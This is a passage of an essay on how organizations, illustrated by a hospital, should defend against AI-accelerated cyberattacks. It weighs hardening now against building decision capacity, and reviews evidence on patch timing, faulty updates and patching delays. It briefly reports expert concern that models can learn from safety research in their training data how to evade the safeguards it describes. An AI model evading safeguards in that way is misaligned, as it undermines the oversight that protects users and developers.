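But the hospital cannot count on help arriving in time. Easterly's pledge was voluntary, and in May she said the United States had still never made software vendors liable the way carmakers are. Two security experts at a 2025 conference asked whether secure by design was winning and answered "Not yet", according to SC Media's *Secure by design?* (2025).

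Shared problems do not always need a long planning phase. Project Glasswing, a joint repair effort, began within days of the public learning about Mythos. Ee and Kraprayoon want quick coordination modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the crash program that produced American Covid vaccines. A hospital can also patch its own servers while a government plans, because different people do the two jobs.

### When strategy becomes an excuse

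Strategy can also become a respectable excuse for putting off work. Smith accepts Easterly's account of the software market but objects to saying that a solution is coming, because he says such talk "gives leadership a permission structure for deferral". A chief executive who expects AI to repair the world's software may not want to pay for a disruptive repair this quarter. Easterly does not recommend waiting. She hopes cyber risk will fall sharply within two to three years, but expects significant disruption along the way and describes defenders as being in a race.

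Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue*, from August 2026, suggests that some companies did wait. Four months after the Mythos announcement, many had larger security budgets but were still debating how to spend them. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace said teams were stuck defining their AI governance strategies, including what counted as an AI risk, and kept returning to research as new models came out. Evan Peña of Armadin, Mandia's company, said leaders were overwhelmed by the number of products they could buy. Snehal Antani of Horizon3.ai advised companies to start with fundamentals such as detecting threats, responding to incidents and fixing known problems.

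All the experts Axios quotes work for companies that sell security products or services, and these companies benefit when customers decide faster. The article does not count the hesitant companies or name one that attackers broke into while it deliberated. It also describes two different problems. The leaders Peña met had money but no priorities, which a strategy ought to supply. Carignan's example is harder for supporters of strategy to answer, because a team can spend months defining AI risk without deciding whether to shut down a single server.

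Aspen Digital's questions are less likely to cause that kind of delay because staff can check most of the answers, such as how many hours a critical patch takes, how many people have administrator access, and when anyone last tested a recovery. A hospital board could probably get through all 11 questions in a week while engineers kept patching.

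## The case for building the capacity to decide later

The third group would start by building the means to decide well once institutions know more about AI agents, rather than with today's fixes or a master plan. These means include skilled staff, reliable information, legal powers and tested proposals. Our hospital might train an engineer to read the record of what its agents did, and sign only contracts that let it leave a supplier within a year. It could do both before it knows whether agents should run its booking system.

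Caleb Watney, head of public policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, argued in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (July 2026) that governments should build this capacity. He doubts that any single solution, such as a landmark law or a treaty with China, will settle how to handle AI, and expects institutions to correct themselves repeatedly as the facts change. Expert advice has already reversed once. Two or three years earlier, AI safety researchers mostly wanted developers to include safety research in models' training text, so that models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because models can learn from it how to evade the safeguards it describes. A law requiring developers to include it would now conflict with that view.

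The essay is partly a recruitment notice, since Watney is hiring people to fund this kind of work, but the argument is much older than Coefficient Giving.

### Muddling through and its critics

Watney's title comes from John von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay about nuclear weapons, automation and control of the climate. Von Neumann, a mathematician who sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission, rejected two master plans, banning dangerous technologies and ending war. He thought a ban would fail because nobody could separate dangerous technologies from useful ones for long. Enforcing it worldwide would also require an authority so powerful that it could exist only if countries had already settled their conflicts. He thought ending war would be better, but noted that the revulsion against war after the First World War had lasted only about twenty years. The safeguard he saw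 remaining was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He also expected the world to need new political institutions, but warned that most first guesses about how technology changes politics turn out wrong.

His own forecasts illustrate the problem. He thought energy might be free within a few decades, and that people would probably be deliberately altering the climate on a vast scale. A government that had organized itself around those predictions would have prepared for conditions that never came about. However, the essay gives little guidance on which small decisions are correct. It names only the human qualities required, "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

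Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, imagined an official who must set policy on inflation. In theory, the official could rank everything people value, from full employment to the safety of small savings, then compare every possible policy, including abolishing markets. That would take a huge amount of research. A more practical official would aim for steady prices, keep one or two other goals in mind and ignore the rest for the moment.

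People who work this way choose their goals and their measures together, as the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* explains in its summary of Lindblom. A hospital may learn how much inconvenience it will accept for security only when it compares two actual login systems. A preference for small changes implies nothing about their speed or direction, according to Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, although critics often took Lindblom for a conservative. A hospital could make fifty small changes in a year and end up with a very different network.

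In 1967 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise called mixed scanning. Etzioni (2016), in *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations*, defines it as a combination of fundamental decisions and smaller ones that prepare for them or work out their details. It includes rules for dividing effort between the two levels and for changing that division when the situation changes. Every month, our hospital might look briefly at all its systems and study two closely. When a much stronger AI model appears, the hospital would spend more time looking across all its systems, in case its basic choices no longer make sense. Mixed scanning is closer than Lindblom's method to what Watney wants, because Watney thinks institutions should be ready to back measures that would seem radical today.

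Some projects do not divide into small steps. Schulman (1975) used crewed spaceflight as an example of a policy that a government cannot pursue piecemeal. Replacing a hospital's records system is a little like that, because the hospital can postpone the decision but cannot split it into smaller ones. If the hospital stops halfway, doctors have to check two systems for each patient's allergies, which may be worse than using either one alone.

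### What governments would build first

The most detailed program comes from Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while they build the ability to regulate it competently. Their case rests on four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and could do so within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to handle them.
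- Governments will eventually have to oversee a technology with such large military uses.
- Governments need years to build the ability to do that.

Supporters of deciding later are wary of early rules because governments have predicted technology badly and find rules hard to undo. In 1992, for example, the US Congress passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete.

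Winter and Bullock therefore begin with proposals to give governments more information. The Biden administration proposed a rule under which, by their account, about five companies would each have sent the government one email every few months with information such as safety test results, but the government later abandoned it. Winter and Bullock would revive this kind of reporting, add independent audits and protect employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. They would also hire more experts than current rules require, so that governments have a reserve in an emergency.

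They also want laws that officials can update. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base model apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the bill. Still, California would have needed a new law to change the threshold, while an agency could have revised it much faster.

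Watney adds proper funding for the US government's AI testing center to the list, along with several organizations. One would investigate AI accidents and near misses, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. Another would spend heavily on running the strongest models in controlled conditions to see how much harm they could do, which would give defenders an earlier warning. Watney also wants supporters to write the exact wording of new laws in advance, because legislatures often act suddenly after a crisis.

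The choice is harder with legal powers, because governments can abuse them. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave broader emergency powers out of their program for this reason. They think the US government already appears to be abusing such powers in a contract dispute with Anthropic, but they accept that a government might need them in a real emergency. A government that followed their program could therefore discover a danger and still be unable to stop it quickly. They argue that better information would at least make drastic action less likely. A hospital has an easier choice, because it loses only a few hours of bookings if a night manager wrongly switches off a booking agent.

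### What it is worth to wait

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. A simple example shows when it is large enough to justify waiting.

Suppose a health ministry must choose a permanent rule for AI agents in hospitals. It could require a person to approve every change an agent makes, or let agents act alone under automatic monitoring. Human approval will be the better rule if agents remain unreliable, and automatic monitoring will be better if attacks come too fast for people to respond. The ministry thinks these two futures are equally likely. The rule it picks will be worth 10 points if it fits the future and −10 if it does not.

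If the ministry chooses today, it has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, so the choice is worth 0 on average. If it waits a year and then knows which future is coming, it will pick the right rule and gain 10. But hospitals will use agents without any rule during that year, and this exposure reduces the gain by 4, to 6.

The ministry could also adopt a reversible interim measure, such as barring agents from changing medical records for a year. Suppose the measure itself causes a loss of 1 and reduces the loss from exposure to 1. Waiting is then worth 10 − 1 − 1 = 8.

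But the ministry may learn nothing during the year. It would then face the same even gamble as before, worth 0, and the delay would have left it worse off.

| Choice | Value if the year settles the question | Value if the year teaches nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Commit now | 0 | 0 |
| Wait with no protection | 6 | −4 |
| Wait with a reversible fix | 8 | −2 |

The ministry will not know in advance whether the year will settle the question. If *p* is the chance that it will, waiting is worth 10*p* − 4 without the fix and 10*p* − 2 with it. Waiting beats committing now only if *p* is above 40% without the fix, or above 20% with it.

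These formulas also give the value of capacity. Suppose *p* is 20% if nobody collects information and 70% if the ministry has good analysts and reports of accidents. With the reversible fix in place, the analysts and reports raise the value of waiting from 0 to 5, so the ministry should be willing to give up as many as 5 points to have them.

The example favors waiting in two ways. First, it assumes the ministry has a good rule for either future. If the only choice were between one rule and no rule at all, knowing the future would be worth 10 half the time and 0 the other half, and waiting with the fix would be worth only 3. Second, it assumes the first decision is permanent. If the ministry could easily replace a bad rule, it would lose less by choosing now.

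Waiting can close off choices too. A hospital that lets agents handle all its bookings for a year may lose the clerks who knew how to do the work, and then find it hard to stop using agents. The interim measure has to prevent that as well as keep attackers out. The hospital could, for example, have clerks run the desk without agents one day a week.

### Whether the year teaches anything

The case for deciding later depends mostly on *p*, which seems high for some questions. For example, AISI's tests of hacking ability led it to revise its estimate of the pace of progress within three months. An institution with the staff to run such tests can learn a lot in a year about what agents can do.

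The ministry may learn much less about which rules work. AISI's tests cannot show whether requiring human approval of every change would protect patients or merely train tired nurses to click "yes". To find out, it would have to try the rule in some hospitals and compare them with others. If it spent the year reading reports about new models, *p* could stay near zero even if the reports were good.

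Institutions can also have the right information and fail to learn from it. Winter and Bullock point out that the International Energy Agency underestimated the growth of solar power for more than a decade, repeatedly predicting that growth would level off or fall while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. They use this to show how badly people judge exponential trends, but it is awkward for their own proposal because the agency had expert staff and new figures every year, which is roughly what they want governments to acquire.

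Watney thinks good institutions also need judgment and an awareness of how they might be wrong. That is sensible, but these qualities are much harder to fund than a testing laboratory. Watney also accepts that evidence cannot settle disagreements about values. If half the country thinks a machine should never make certain medical decisions, and the other half cares only about results, a year of tests will probably not get them to agree. Waiting for information would then just delay a decision that voters or their representatives have to make anyway.

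### Capacity takes years to build

A more practical objection comes from Winter and Bullock's own fourth assumption. Hiring scarce experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible laws takes years, while agents are improving within months. They see this as a reason to start at once, since a government that waits for unmistakable danger will probably be too late. They are right, but starting early does not protect anyone in the meantime.

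In the ministry example, suppose the answer takes three years instead of one. Without the reversible fix, the ministry loses 4 a year from exposure, and waiting is worth 10 − 12 = −2. With the fix, it loses only 1 a year, and waiting is worth 10 − 1 − 3 = 6. A long wait therefore makes sense only if somebody also applies the fix. But the fix may work less well as agents improve. If the yearly loss doubled from 1 to 2 to 4, waiting three years would be worth 2, and waiting a fourth would reduce that to −6.

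Governments took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and Watney expects them to have much less time with AI. One suggested shortcut is to build technical organizations outside government, where they can grow faster, and bring them in later if necessary. Another is to give two or three organizations the same mission and let them try different approaches. METR, a private group that measures AI progress, shows that useful expertise can grow outside government, though it cannot make anyone act on its findings.

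Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost without limit, because so much is at stake that a measure would be worth its cost even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing. But money cannot quickly produce experienced people. Private employers can pay many times what governments do, and an expert a ministry hires may come from a hospital or power company that also needs help. Our hospital, with four security engineers, can hardly keep one free for a decision that may come in 2028. This week it could start keeping full records of its agents' actions, but it would still need someone with the time and skill to read them.

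## Whether faster patching prevents break-ins

Supporters of hardening now want our hospital's engineers to spend nearly all their time fixing known weaknesses. That makes sense only if patching sooner would often keep attackers out. Sometimes it would not, because attackers may use a flaw before a patch exists or get in with a stolen password. Some patches also cause damage.

### What a month's delay costs

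Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022), in *Software Updates Strategies*, tested the value of quick updates using records of real attacks. They studied advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that choose particular targets and keep attacking them, for reasons ranging from sabotage to money. They used more than 500 reports and blog posts to build a database of 86 groups and about 350 campaigns between 2008 and January 2020.

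The attackers used at least one software flaw in 162 of those campaigns. In 119 of these, they used only flaws already listed in a public US database. So even skilled attackers mostly relied on flaws their victims could have known about.

The researchers then imagined an organization that ran five common Windows programs: Microsoft Office, Adobe's Acrobat Reader, Flash Player and Air, and the software that runs Java programs. For each month, they worked out which versions the organization would have had installed under different update policies, and whether any campaign exploited those versions. They counted a campaign as successful if it could have got in through any of the five programs in at least one month. They compared four policies:

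- **Immediate:** install every new version on release.
- **Planned:** install every new version, but only after one, three or seven months of testing.
- **Reactive:** do nothing until someone publishes a flaw in the installed version, then install a safe version after the same delay.
- **Informed reactive:** do the same, but start the clock when someone reserves an entry for the flaw in the public catalog. An organization might pay a specialist firm for this early warning.

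The delays reflect normal practice. In the survey the researchers used, about a quarter of organizations updated weekly and 57.5% updated monthly. The table omits the informed reactive policy because its results were almost the same as those of the reactive policy.

| Policy | Updates installed over the period | Campaigns that could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 360 | 22.2% to 58.3% |
| Planned, one month | 357 | 58.3% to 63.9% |
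| Reactive, one month | 44 | 61.1% to 66.7% |
| Planned, three months | 350 | 72.2% to 75.0% |
| Reactive, three months | 44 | 73.6% to 76.4% |
| Planned, seven months | 337 | 86.1% to 87.5% |
| Reactive, seven months | 44 | 84.7% to 86.1% |

Each row has a range because most reports gave only the month of an attack. When an update and an attack fell in the same month, their order is unknown. The lower figure applies if the update came first, and the higher figure if the attack did.

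Di Tizio and colleagues report that waiting one month multiplied the odds of compromise by 4.9, and waiting three months by 9.1. The probability of compromise rises less than the odds do. When 22.2% of campaigns succeed, the odds of success are 2 to 7, and when 58.3% succeed, they are 7 to 5. The odds are 4.9 times as high in the second case, but the probability is only about 2.6 times as high.

Even in the best case, 22.2% of campaigns compromised the organization that updated immediately (95% confidence interval 14% to 33%). Some of these attacks would have succeeded under any update policy, because attackers first used about 40% of the flaws in the database before anyone had published them.

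These results support fast patching, and the largest possible gain comes from patching immediately. Cutting the delay from three months to one would have stopped about 14 more campaigns in every 100. Cutting it from one month to nothing would have stopped another 36, but only if the organization acted before the attacker whenever both acted in the same month. If the attacker always acted first in those months, an organization that patched immediately did no better than one that waited a month but always acted before the attacker when both acted in the same month. A hospital that patches in two weeks would fall between 22% and 58%, but monthly data cannot show where.

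The finding about the number of updates gives more support to strategy. An organization that needed a month for testing could install 44 updates instead of 357 and get nearly the same protection. The difference was about three campaigns in 100, too small to distinguish from chance. Our hospital could therefore save a lot of testing by skipping updates that fix no published flaw, but it would still have to install the 44 that do.

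The test covered only roughly 70 campaigns, or 44% of those that used software flaws, and only campaigns that someone had detected and publicly described. The researchers also assumed that an organization updates all its machines at once and that a group never gives up an exploit. They treat their success rates as upper limits. The rates apply only to an organization that one of these groups has decided to attack, and most hospitals do not know how likely they are to be chosen.

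### Attacks that no patch would stop

In more than half of the campaigns, the attackers used no software flaw. Most relied on spear phishing, deceptive messages sent to chosen people. Massacci and Di Tizio (2023) conclude in *Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* that the usual advice to keep everything up to date is "security theatre". They think organizations should rush to fix only disclosed flaws, and that the law should make vendors liable for defective software.

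They also blame vendors for mixing security fixes with new features, so customers cannot tell which updates are urgent. One WhatsApp update fixed a critical flaw that the spyware company NSO Group had exploited, but the only change listed in the release note was that users could now see stickers in full size.

That complaint is fair, but their results do not show that updates are useless. About 46 of every 100 campaigns in the database used a software flaw. If the five tested programs were typical, about 10 of those 46 would have succeeded against an organization that updated at once, and about 27 against one that waited a month. Updating at once would therefore prevent about 17 break-ins per 100 campaigns, which is a large benefit for a single measure. If the attackers always moved first within the month, however, it would prevent only about three.

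More recent records suggest that patching matters more than it used to. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports figures from Verizon's annual study, which covered more than 22,000 breaches in the year to October 2025. Attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% the year before. Stolen passwords accounted for 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren't Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026). Software flaws had overtaken stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years.

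Flaws accounted for 31% of these break-ins, a large and growing share, which supports the case for faster patching. But even perfect patching would have prevented less than that share, because attackers used some flaws before a patch existed. The 31% also includes old flaws that organizations had left unpatched and could have fixed without rushing.

Some of the flaws were probably on machines the victim did not run. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 48% of breaches involved a third party, such as a supplier. A hospital can press a supplier to patch but cannot install the patch itself.

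### More repairs and a longer backlog

Verizon's study, which covered more than 13,000 organizations, also found that only 26% of KEV flaws were fully fixed and that the median repair time was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. The typical organization had 16 of these flaws to patch, up from 11. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* reports that Verizon blames the slowdown on the growing number of flaws, though organizations also have internal reasons for delay.

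The security company Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion repair records and published its own longer analysis, *The Broken Physics of Remediation*. The analysis counts each flaw on each machine separately, so one flaw on ten hospital servers counts as ten items. By this measure, the workload from KEV flaws rose from 68.7 million items in 2021–22 to 527.3 million in 2024–25. Four weeks after CISA added a flaw to the KEV catalog, 35% of the affected machines still had it, up from 27% a year earlier. After a year, 9% still had it, or about 47 million unrepaired items.

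Qualys also gives a median repair time of 9 days, which measures something different from Verizon's 43. The 9-day figure counts individual machines and leaves out those that were never fixed. If our hospital has a flaw on ten servers, patches eight within 9 days and the ninth on day 43, and forgets the tenth, its median repair time is 9 days or less. An attacker could still use the flaw on the tenth server.

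The median repair time stayed at 9 days for two years while the average fell from 32 days to 24, so engineers were not getting slower at the repairs they finished. They were falling behind even though they were finishing more repairs than ever. Part of the increase in workload may come from CISA adding more flaws to its catalog, but Qualys says the number of organizations in its data grew only modestly.

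Qualys, which sells products that automate repair, concludes that manual repair has reached something like a physical limit and that organizations must automate it. The records support its description of the backlog better than its remedy. In all four years, about 60% of newly detected KEV flaws were still open after a week. That could be the limit of human speed, or many organizations could have chosen to test patches for a week or two. The data also don't include information on break-ins, so nobody can tell from them how many of the 47 million unrepaired items ever let an attacker in.

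In the company's *Threat Research Report*, Abbasi (2026) looked at the most critical flaws that attackers had used over four years and found that they had weaponized half of them before a patch existed. Manual repair was too slow 88% of the time. But even a hospital that used automation to install every patch within a minute would have been exposed to half of these flaws until patches were released, and would have needed other defenses, such as keeping the affected server off the internet. Still, 15% of organizations had patched by the time CISA listed a flaw, so it is possible to patch faster than the typical organization does.

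All these figures predate Mythos. Verizon's data and the Qualys workload records end in October 2025, and Abbasi published in March 2026, the month before Anthropic announced the model. Verizon's researchers thought AI was mostly helping attackers do familiar things faster, but added that this assessment "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published".

### When the fix does the damage

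Faster patching carries a risk because some fixes are wrong. *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) examined fixes to large operating systems, including Linux and a commercial one. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the sampled fixes for bugs found after release were incorrect and affected users. Programmers who had never worked on the relevant files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes. The study covered bugs of every kind, so the rate for security patches could differ.

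*Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) traced 112 security patches for flaws from 1999 to 2001 and found that vendors had revised or withdrawn 20 of them, or 18%. In half of those cases, more than two weeks passed before anyone announced a problem. Faulty patches are a real risk, but vendors test patches differently now, so the 18% rate may not apply to this winter's patches.

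A patch can also work as intended and leave most of the danger in place. In the first half of 2022, Google's Project Zero counted 18 flaws that attackers had used before a patch was available. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. For example, the maker of the hospital's booking software might add a length check to the surname field but forget the address field. An attacker who studied that patch would know what kind of mistake to look for. Installing the patch on the first day would not protect a hospital from an attack through the address field.

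The most expensive recent failure came from an update to security software. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent new detection settings to Windows computers that ran its monitoring program. An error in the settings made the program read memory it should not have, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already failed. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

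The update changed detection settings rather than patching a flaw, so it is not evidence of how often patches fail. But it does show how much harm one bad update can do when everybody installs it at once. Even customers who had chosen to run an older version of CrowdStrike's program were not protected, because that choice did not apply to detection settings. CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages and give customers more control over them. A hospital can do something similar with ordinary patches by trying them on a few unimportant machines first.

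Vendors that use AI to write patches in a hurry may release more bad ones. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* describes a test on six recent flaws that needed complicated fixes. Only 26% of the AI-written patches removed the flaw without changing how the program worked or creating new security problems. Some of the instructions the models received were inaccurate, which probably lowered the score, and six flaws are a small sample. Still, customers would have good reason to delay installing a vendor's patches if it shipped AI-written ones like these unchecked.

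### How long to wait before installing a patch

Beattie and colleagues also built a model for deciding when to install a patch. It compares two expected costs on each day *t* after the patch comes out:

- **Cost of patching** = (chance that the patch is bad and nobody has noticed yet) × (cost of recovering from a bad patch) + (cost of installing it)
- **Cost of not patching** = (chance of a break-in by day *t*) × (cost of recovering from a break-in)

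Installing a patch becomes less risky over time, because other people install it and report problems, but waiting also gives attackers time to learn to use the flaw. An organization should patch when waiting any longer would do more harm than good.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the attackers. Suppose a bad patch and a break-in would cost our hospital the same amount, and installing the patch costs nothing. The patch has a 4% chance of being bad. That risk halves for every three days that pass without reports of trouble, to 2% on day 3 and 1% on day 6. The unpatched server faces a constant daily risk of a break-in. The table adds the two risks and gives the expected loss as a percentage of the cost of one break-in.

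| Day of installation | Expected loss at 0.1% risk a day | Expected loss at 1% risk a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 10.0 |
| 43 | 4.2 | 35.1 |

The hospital should wait about 10 days before patching if the daily risk of a break-in is 0.1%, but patch at once if it is 1%. Waiting initially reduces the risk of a bad patch by about 0.9 percentage points a day (4% × ln 2 ÷ 3). If the daily break-in risk is higher than that, even a short wait adds more risk than it removes. If it is 0.1%, waiting lowers the total risk until about day 10, when the benefit of another day has also fallen to 0.1 points.

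Beattie and colleagues used a slightly different rule, which was to patch on the day when the two risks become equal. That is about day 7 at the lower risk and day 2 at the higher one. Total risk is lowest when waiting one more day adds as much risk as it removes. This isn't necessarily the day when the two risks are equal, although they describe it that way.

The last row of the table uses Verizon's median of 43 days. Even at the lower risk, waiting that long is slightly worse than installing an untested patch on the first day. With these numbers, a hospital that waits 43 days cannot defend its delay as caution.

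The assumption that a break-in and a bad patch do equal harm also favors waiting. A bad patch may disrupt the hospital for a morning while engineers restore the old version, but a break-in may leave it without patient records for weeks. If a break-in does ten times as much harm, the hospital should patch at once even at a daily risk of 0.1%. Less reliable patches strengthen the case for waiting. With the 18% failure rate from 1999–2001, and half of the problems coming to light within 17.5 days, the best wait would be about 50 days if the harms were equal and the daily risk were 0.1%. At a daily risk of 1%, the hospital should still patch immediately.

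The daily risk is the hardest number to estimate, and it varies widely between systems. Once a working exploit is public, the risk may well be above 1% a day for a booking page that anyone on the internet can reach. It may be below 0.1% for a canteen menu screen on its own network. A single deadline for every patch would therefore be too slow for the booking page and needlessly risky for the menu screen. The hospital can apply the model only if it knows which machines it has and who can reach them, as supporters of strategy have been saying.

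Waiting also works only if other people install the patch first. Beattie and colleagues joke in a footnote that their advice would become much less effective if everyone followed it. A hospital with a spare copy of its booking system can test the patch itself and find problems in an afternoon that it might otherwise not hear about for a week. If testing halved the remaining risk every day instead of every three days, the best wait would be about a day and a half, even at a 1% daily risk. The model also leaves out the option of switching the system off until the patch is ready, which CISA's directive allows.

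### Patching compared with other defenses

Engineers who spend time on patching have less time for other work. Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies, eleven from industry and seven from universities, that linked security measures to harm at real organizations. Reducing the attack surface (the parts of an organization's systems that an attacker can reach) had the strongest link to better results, followed by fast patching.

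The insurance broker Marsh compared its clients' answers about their security with their later insurance claims. Clients that said they used hardening techniques were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The figure was 2.92 for tight control of administrator accounts and 1.44 for a second login check, the lowest of the 11 measures Marsh tested. The insurer Coalition found that customers with an unfixed critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. Customers running software that its maker no longer supported, which faster patching would not help, were 3.69 times as likely to make one.

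The low score for login checks is odd, because Microsoft found that they reduced the risk to individual accounts by 99%. Woods and Seymour suspect that organizations apply the checks unevenly, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. They conclude that how well an organization carries out a measure matters more than whether it has adopted it. For example, a hospital might require a second login check from everyone except the contractor who maintains its scanners, which would leave the contractor's account less protected.

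Almost all of this evidence is correlational. Organizations that patch quickly probably also have better staff and newer equipment, which would make patching look more effective than it is. In one study, for example, 69% of extortion victims with a second login check paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without one. A login check doesn't restore locked files, so the difference probably reflects how well those organizations were run in general.

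Researchers have also tended to study what they can see from outside an organization. An internet scan can reveal an exposed server or outdated software, but not whether anyone reads the logs. Woods and Seymour both had positions at the insurer Coalition when they wrote the review, and Coalition's data are part of their evidence. This does not seem to have biased them toward measures an insurer could sell, since the ones they rank highest are mostly routine work for an organization's own staff.

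Going by the ranking, our hospital should first shut down or hide the systems that outsiders don't need to reach, then patch the rest. Shutting systems down also leaves fewer to patch. But a hospital can remove only some of its systems. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of sites and addresses a company managed explained 71% of the differences in abuse of their networks, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A large hospital will attract more trouble than a small clinic even if its engineers do everything right.

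### What older attacks show about AI-speed attackers

Di Tizio and colleagues studied attacks from a time when skilled people had to write exploits by hand. Their results still show that delay increased the risk from fairly slow attackers, and there is no obvious reason why it would matter less against fast ones. But the benefit of patching quickly depends on whether the patch or the attack comes first within a month. If AI agents can produce an exploit overnight, a hospital that patches within two weeks will more often be attacked before it patches, and its risk will move from the 22% end of the range toward 58%. To regain some of that protection, it would have to patch within days or hours.

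The finding that 12% of the updates gave nearly the same protection is the one most likely to stop being true. It depended partly on the 86 groups using only 118 different flaws over twelve years, probably because finding and exploiting each one took skill and time. If exploits become easy to produce, attackers can use far more of them. An agent could also compare each new version of a program with the old one and find flaws that the vendor fixed without announcing them, so a hospital that waits for someone to publish the flaw would not know it was in danger.

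By the end of 2025, there was only limited evidence that attackers were using a larger share of new flaws. Qualys counted the new flaws that attackers could use remotely, had working exploits for and were known to be using. It found 131 in 2022 and 357 in 2025, but the total number of new flaws nearly doubled over that period, so the share rose only from 0.52% to 0.74%. Rapid7, another security company, found that attackers had used 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws in 2025, compared with 71 the year before. Because attackers were still using less than 1% of the flaws researchers disclosed, choosing carefully which ones to patch could still save a hospital a great deal of work. These counts predate Mythos, and a sharp rise in the share during 2026 would be a strong reason to stop skipping updates.

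Cheap agents could also change how often a hospital is attacked, which the study did not estimate. Suppose a group that uses software flaws targets our hospital once in ten years. Updating at once instead of after a month would prevent at most about 0.36 break-ins over the decade. If such attacks came once a year, the same policy would prevent up to 3.6. Faster patching could therefore become more valuable even if each patch were no more effective.

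The five programs in the study are a poor match for the hospital's most exposed systems. Adobe has discontinued Flash Player, and attackers usually reached these programs by getting an employee to open a file or visit a website. Only seven of the 162 campaigns that used software flaws exploited a program facing the public internet. The hospital's booking page is that kind of program, and an agent can attack it at any hour without fooling anyone. The old data are therefore of little use for estimating how many hours the hospital has to patch it.

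## Why known fixes stay undone

Our hospital took 30 days to install a PHP patch that already existed. More engineers or better tools would have shortened the delay if its engineers spent that month working through a queue. But if they spent most of it waiting for somebody to approve an hour of downtime, the hospital would have needed to change how it makes decisions, and telling the engineers to hurry would have done little.

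Employers sometimes blame one person for such a delay. *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the bureau's cyber chief blamed a data breach on the contractor's failure to apply an available fix. The breach exposed personal details of thousands of FBI employees, according to *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* (Winter and Satter, 2026). The blame may be fair, but a well-run organization would also have someone check that the contractor had installed the fix.

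### Waiting for other people

*Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues, 2022) studied the records of an Australian state health agency that paid an American multinational to patch the operating systems of its 1,500 servers. Eight teams from the two organizations met every two weeks and logged their patching tasks in spreadsheets. The researchers read the entries from October 2016 to May 2021 and observed 66 of the meetings.

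The agency's rules allowed four weeks from a patch's release to its installation, and 48 hours for high-risk patches. Of 232 closed tasks, the researchers excluded 43 for reasons such as duplicate entries or missing end dates. Of the remaining 189, 132 (about 70%) were late.

Most of the 132 delays had more than one cause, and the researchers counted 417 causes in all. The table leaves out failures of planning and execution, which were a small share of the total.

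| Reason for delay | Share of the 417 reasons |
|---|---|
| Poor coordination between teams, customers and vendors | 24.9% |
| Late information or patches from other teams or vendors | 16.8% |
| Complicated or faulty patches | 13.7% |
| Work that needed human expertise | 13.4% |
| Too few staff, or too little time or equipment | 9.6% |
| Internal approvals, policies and schedules | 7.4% |
| Limits on downtime | 6.0% |
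| Shortcomings of patching tools | 4.6% |

Installation accounted for 54% of the delays, and testing and the checks after installation accounted for 15% each. In May 2019, for example, engineers found that a nightly backup was running during the hours set aside for patching one server, so they asked to move the patching to the morning. Five weeks later, the managers who had to approve the change had not replied. In another case, staff expected to upgrade an old web browser in a week, but it took 11 months. Almost four months in, they were still checking whether anyone had approved the price.

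Coordination, late information and internal approvals made up 49% of the reasons for delay. Shortages of staff, time and equipment made up less than 10%, or 23% if we add the work that needed human expertise. This suggests our hospital would gain more from settling who approves downtime than from hiring a fifth engineer. AI tools that test patches would also leave much of the delay in place. One participant said staff always called the ambulance service before patching its systems, even when they already had approval, to avoid shutting one down at a bad moment.

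However, the percentages make the division between effort and organization look clearer than it is. If an overworked manager answers an email three weeks late, the delay would count as a coordination problem, though the cause is a lack of staff. The percentages also measure how often a reason came up, not how many days of delay it caused. The spreadsheets contain 268 tasks from more than four years, far fewer than the patches that 1,500 servers need, so they probably cover mostly the troublesome cases. The agency had also outsourced its patching, which gave it more handovers than a hospital whose own engineers do the work.

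The teams had remedies, such as making one person responsible for each task, agreeing on patching hours with customers early, and running a service on a backup server while the main one restarted. Dissanayake and colleagues listed 17 such remedies but did not measure how much time any of them saved.

### How Equifax missed its own deadline

Equifax, an American company that keeps credit records, had a strict rule for urgent patches in 2017 and still lost data on nearly 148 million people. Investigations by the US House and Senate and by GAO established what happened:

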